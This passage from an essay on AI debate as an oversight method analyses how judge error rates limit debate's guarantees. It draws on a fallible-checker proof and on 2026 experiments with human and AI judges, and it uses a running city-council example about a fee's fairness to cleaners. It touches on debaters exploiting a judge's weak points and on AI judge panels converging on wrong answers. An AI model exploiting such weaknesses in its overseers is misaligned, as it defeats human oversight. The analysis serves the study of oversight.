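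The reply is more useful for errors that people do not all share. A resident might answer a question about cleaners in ten seconds and give a different answer after meeting some. A team with time to find out how the charge affects cleaners would show how often this happens, and such mistakes may be a large share of all errors. Roger Dearnaley, another commenter, went further and argued for replacing the single ε with a detailed account of when people err. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or stressed, and manipulation can push their mistakes in a predictable direction. Researchers could study much of this without an answer key by asking the same people the same questions when they are rested and when they are not. They would have to assume that the rested answers are better, but few people would dispute that. The comparison would not show whether Carol is wrong, because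 she gives the same answer when she is rested.

The council could also define an error as a disagreement with the better-resourced team. Then s is zero, and the council can measure ε by sampling. The guarantee would be that a winning argument holds up despite the differences between ordinary judges and the team. This would protect the city from haste and ignorance, but not from a mistake that every available judge makes, because the definition doesn't count such a mistake as an error.

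### Tuning ε to what remains useful

Irving's second reply is to choose ε to keep the system competitive, instead of choosing it by what is safe. Developers would raise ε until the system stopped making progress on its task, then lower it a little. He says this option "isn't amazing" but expects developers will have to set many safety parameters this way. Any ε above zero still rules out some fragile arguments, and developers would be using as much protection as the task allowed.

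AI developers can often tell when progress stops, for example because new training methods no longer improve test scores. A council has no test score for fairness, so it could only observe that Alice had stopped winning debates. From that it could learn how robust the available arguments were, but not how often the judge was wrong.

The gap between the two can be large. Suppose every useful argument takes the majority of 12 answers, all 12 are in favour, a tie counts as no, and the million questions are again equally likely. Such an argument still holds if five answers are reversed but fails if six are, so the largest ε it can tolerate is five in a million. Carol's 500 wrong answers amount to 500 in a million, a hundred times as many. The council's own rule, which requires every group to pass, fails if even one answer is reversed. The competitive standard would therefore require an ε so low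 that Bob could overwrite nothing, which would put him back in the original protocol, where Carol's answer stands.

### A checker with two error rates

Zhang and colleagues avoid the question of whether the judge defines correctness, because their model covers only claims that are already true or false, and the person is simply a fallible checker. Two numbers describe how the person's checks can fail:

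- *q* is the highest chance that a check lets a false claim pass, even when the person carries it out properly.
- *c* is the lowest chance that the person carries out the check properly.

Together they mean that, in practice, a false claim passes a check with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q). The person starts with an evidence score of 1 and divides it by this limit each time the claim passes a check. A failed check ends the review, and the person accepts the claim once the score reaches 1/δ. Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of ever accepting a false claim is then at most δ, whatever the AI system does.

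More checks give a true claim more chances to be rejected through human error. In one example, a person reviews the product of two matrices with a quick random test that catches a wrong product at least half the time. Under the assumed reliability figures, five tests accept a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time and a right one at least 91% of the time. Multiplying the matrices by hand is an exact check, but people make more mistakes doing it, and they could accept a wrong product up to 6.2% of the time.

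The guarantee depends on knowing q and c, and both depend on what makes a claim false. Zhang and colleagues place "contested judgments" outside their guarantees, along with creative work and finding out what people prefer. The claim that the charge is fair could enter the model only under some definition of when it is false:

| The claim is false if | Carol makes an error when | Whether the council can measure c |
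|---|---|---|
| Carol would reject it after full reflection | She misreads a figure or answers too fast | Yes, by asking her again later |
| Most informed residents would reject it | Her answer differs from theirs | Yes, with a survey |
| The charge is unfair, whatever anyone thinks | She gives the cleaners no weight, if their interests do count | No |

The first two definitions treat fairness as a fact about Carol or about the residents, so the mathematics works as it does for matrices. The third is closest to what people usually mean when they argue about fairness, but the model fails under that definition.

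Suppose the charge is unfair only because of what it does to cleaners. The council checks one of its 50 groups at random, so a correct check exposes the problem one time in 50, and q is 0.98. Carol judges the other 49 groups correctly, so she is right about 98% of the groups. If the council used that average as c, each pass would count as slight evidence that the charge is fair, and 152 passes would be enough to accept that claim with δ at 5%. Carol passes every group, so the council would accept the false claim every time instead of at most 5% of the time.

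Zhang and colleagues rule this out by requiring c to hold for every check that can come up, and they warn that an average success rate is not evidence that it does. On the question about cleaners, Carol's chance of checking properly is zero. The limit on false passes is then 1, so no number of passes counts as evidence. But the council could apply this safeguard only if it knew that cleaners are the group Carol gets wrong.

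### Judges who correct themselves

Debate would need less protection from judges' errors if it helped judges notice those errors. The best recent evidence on this comes from 2026 experiments in which Carro and colleagues gave people debates about little-known science and technology. The average results improved, and the detailed results show which people changed their minds.

The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements on ten topics. In one pair about supersonic aircraft, the United States in the 1970s either banned supersonic passenger flights and held back an existing market, or funded exploratory research and gave up. Before choosing between the two statements, each participant said whether supersonic aircraft had ever been developed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued their assigned sides in turns of up to 100 words.

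| Judges in the main debate condition | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 47 with a true belief about the topic | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| 45 with a false belief about the topic | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| All 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |

Most of the improvement came from people who started with a false belief, although only the change for all 92 people together was statistically significant. Confidence also rose, from 58 to 68 on a 100-point scale. Among people who heard a single AI adviser, confidence rose more, from 57 to 73, while accuracy fell slightly. Rising confidence was therefore a poor sign that people had become more accurate. When the researchers grouped judges of the same debate into threes and counted their votes, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%.

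Debate had mixed effects on AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a change that could be due to chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72% to 48%. Among models instructed to hold false beliefs, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 4% to 20% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13% to 8%. Developers who replace human judges with models to save time cannot assume that the models will correct themselves as people did.

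Carro and colleagues also had AI judges discuss their verdicts in panels, which is relevant to Irving's suggestion of using better-resourced teams. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority who were right gave up their answer 16.5% of the time, while those who were wrong adopted the right answer only 8.6% of the time. When the panel mixed different models and personas, right judges in the minority gave up their answer 11.1% of the time, and wrong ones adopted the right answer 27.8% of the time. A team whose members think alike can persuade a dissenter to give up a correct answer, so the council could not count on a larger panel of people like Carol to find her mistake.

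These experiments measured correction under favourable conditions. The researchers chose unfamiliar subjects partly because people hold weak beliefs about them, and a single fact could show a participant that supersonic airliners had existed. Carol, by contrast, already knows about the wage and the bus. The debaters also argued fixed statements and were not trained against these judges, so the results describe average performance rather than performance when debaters search for a judge's weak points.

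Carro and colleagues considered using subjective questions but decided against it because, they explain, such questions could show whether debate changes people's beliefs but not whether it improves their judgement. They plan a separate study with other measures, such as bias and fairness. In their experiment, 23 of the 92 judges changed their answer, 19 from false to true and four from true to false. These labels come from an answer key that the researchers compiled from reliable sources, without having experts in each field check it. If 19 of 92 residents moved from "acceptable" to "unacceptable" after a debate about the cleaners and four moved the other way, Dan would say that debate had corrected 19 people and misled four, and Carol would say the reverse.
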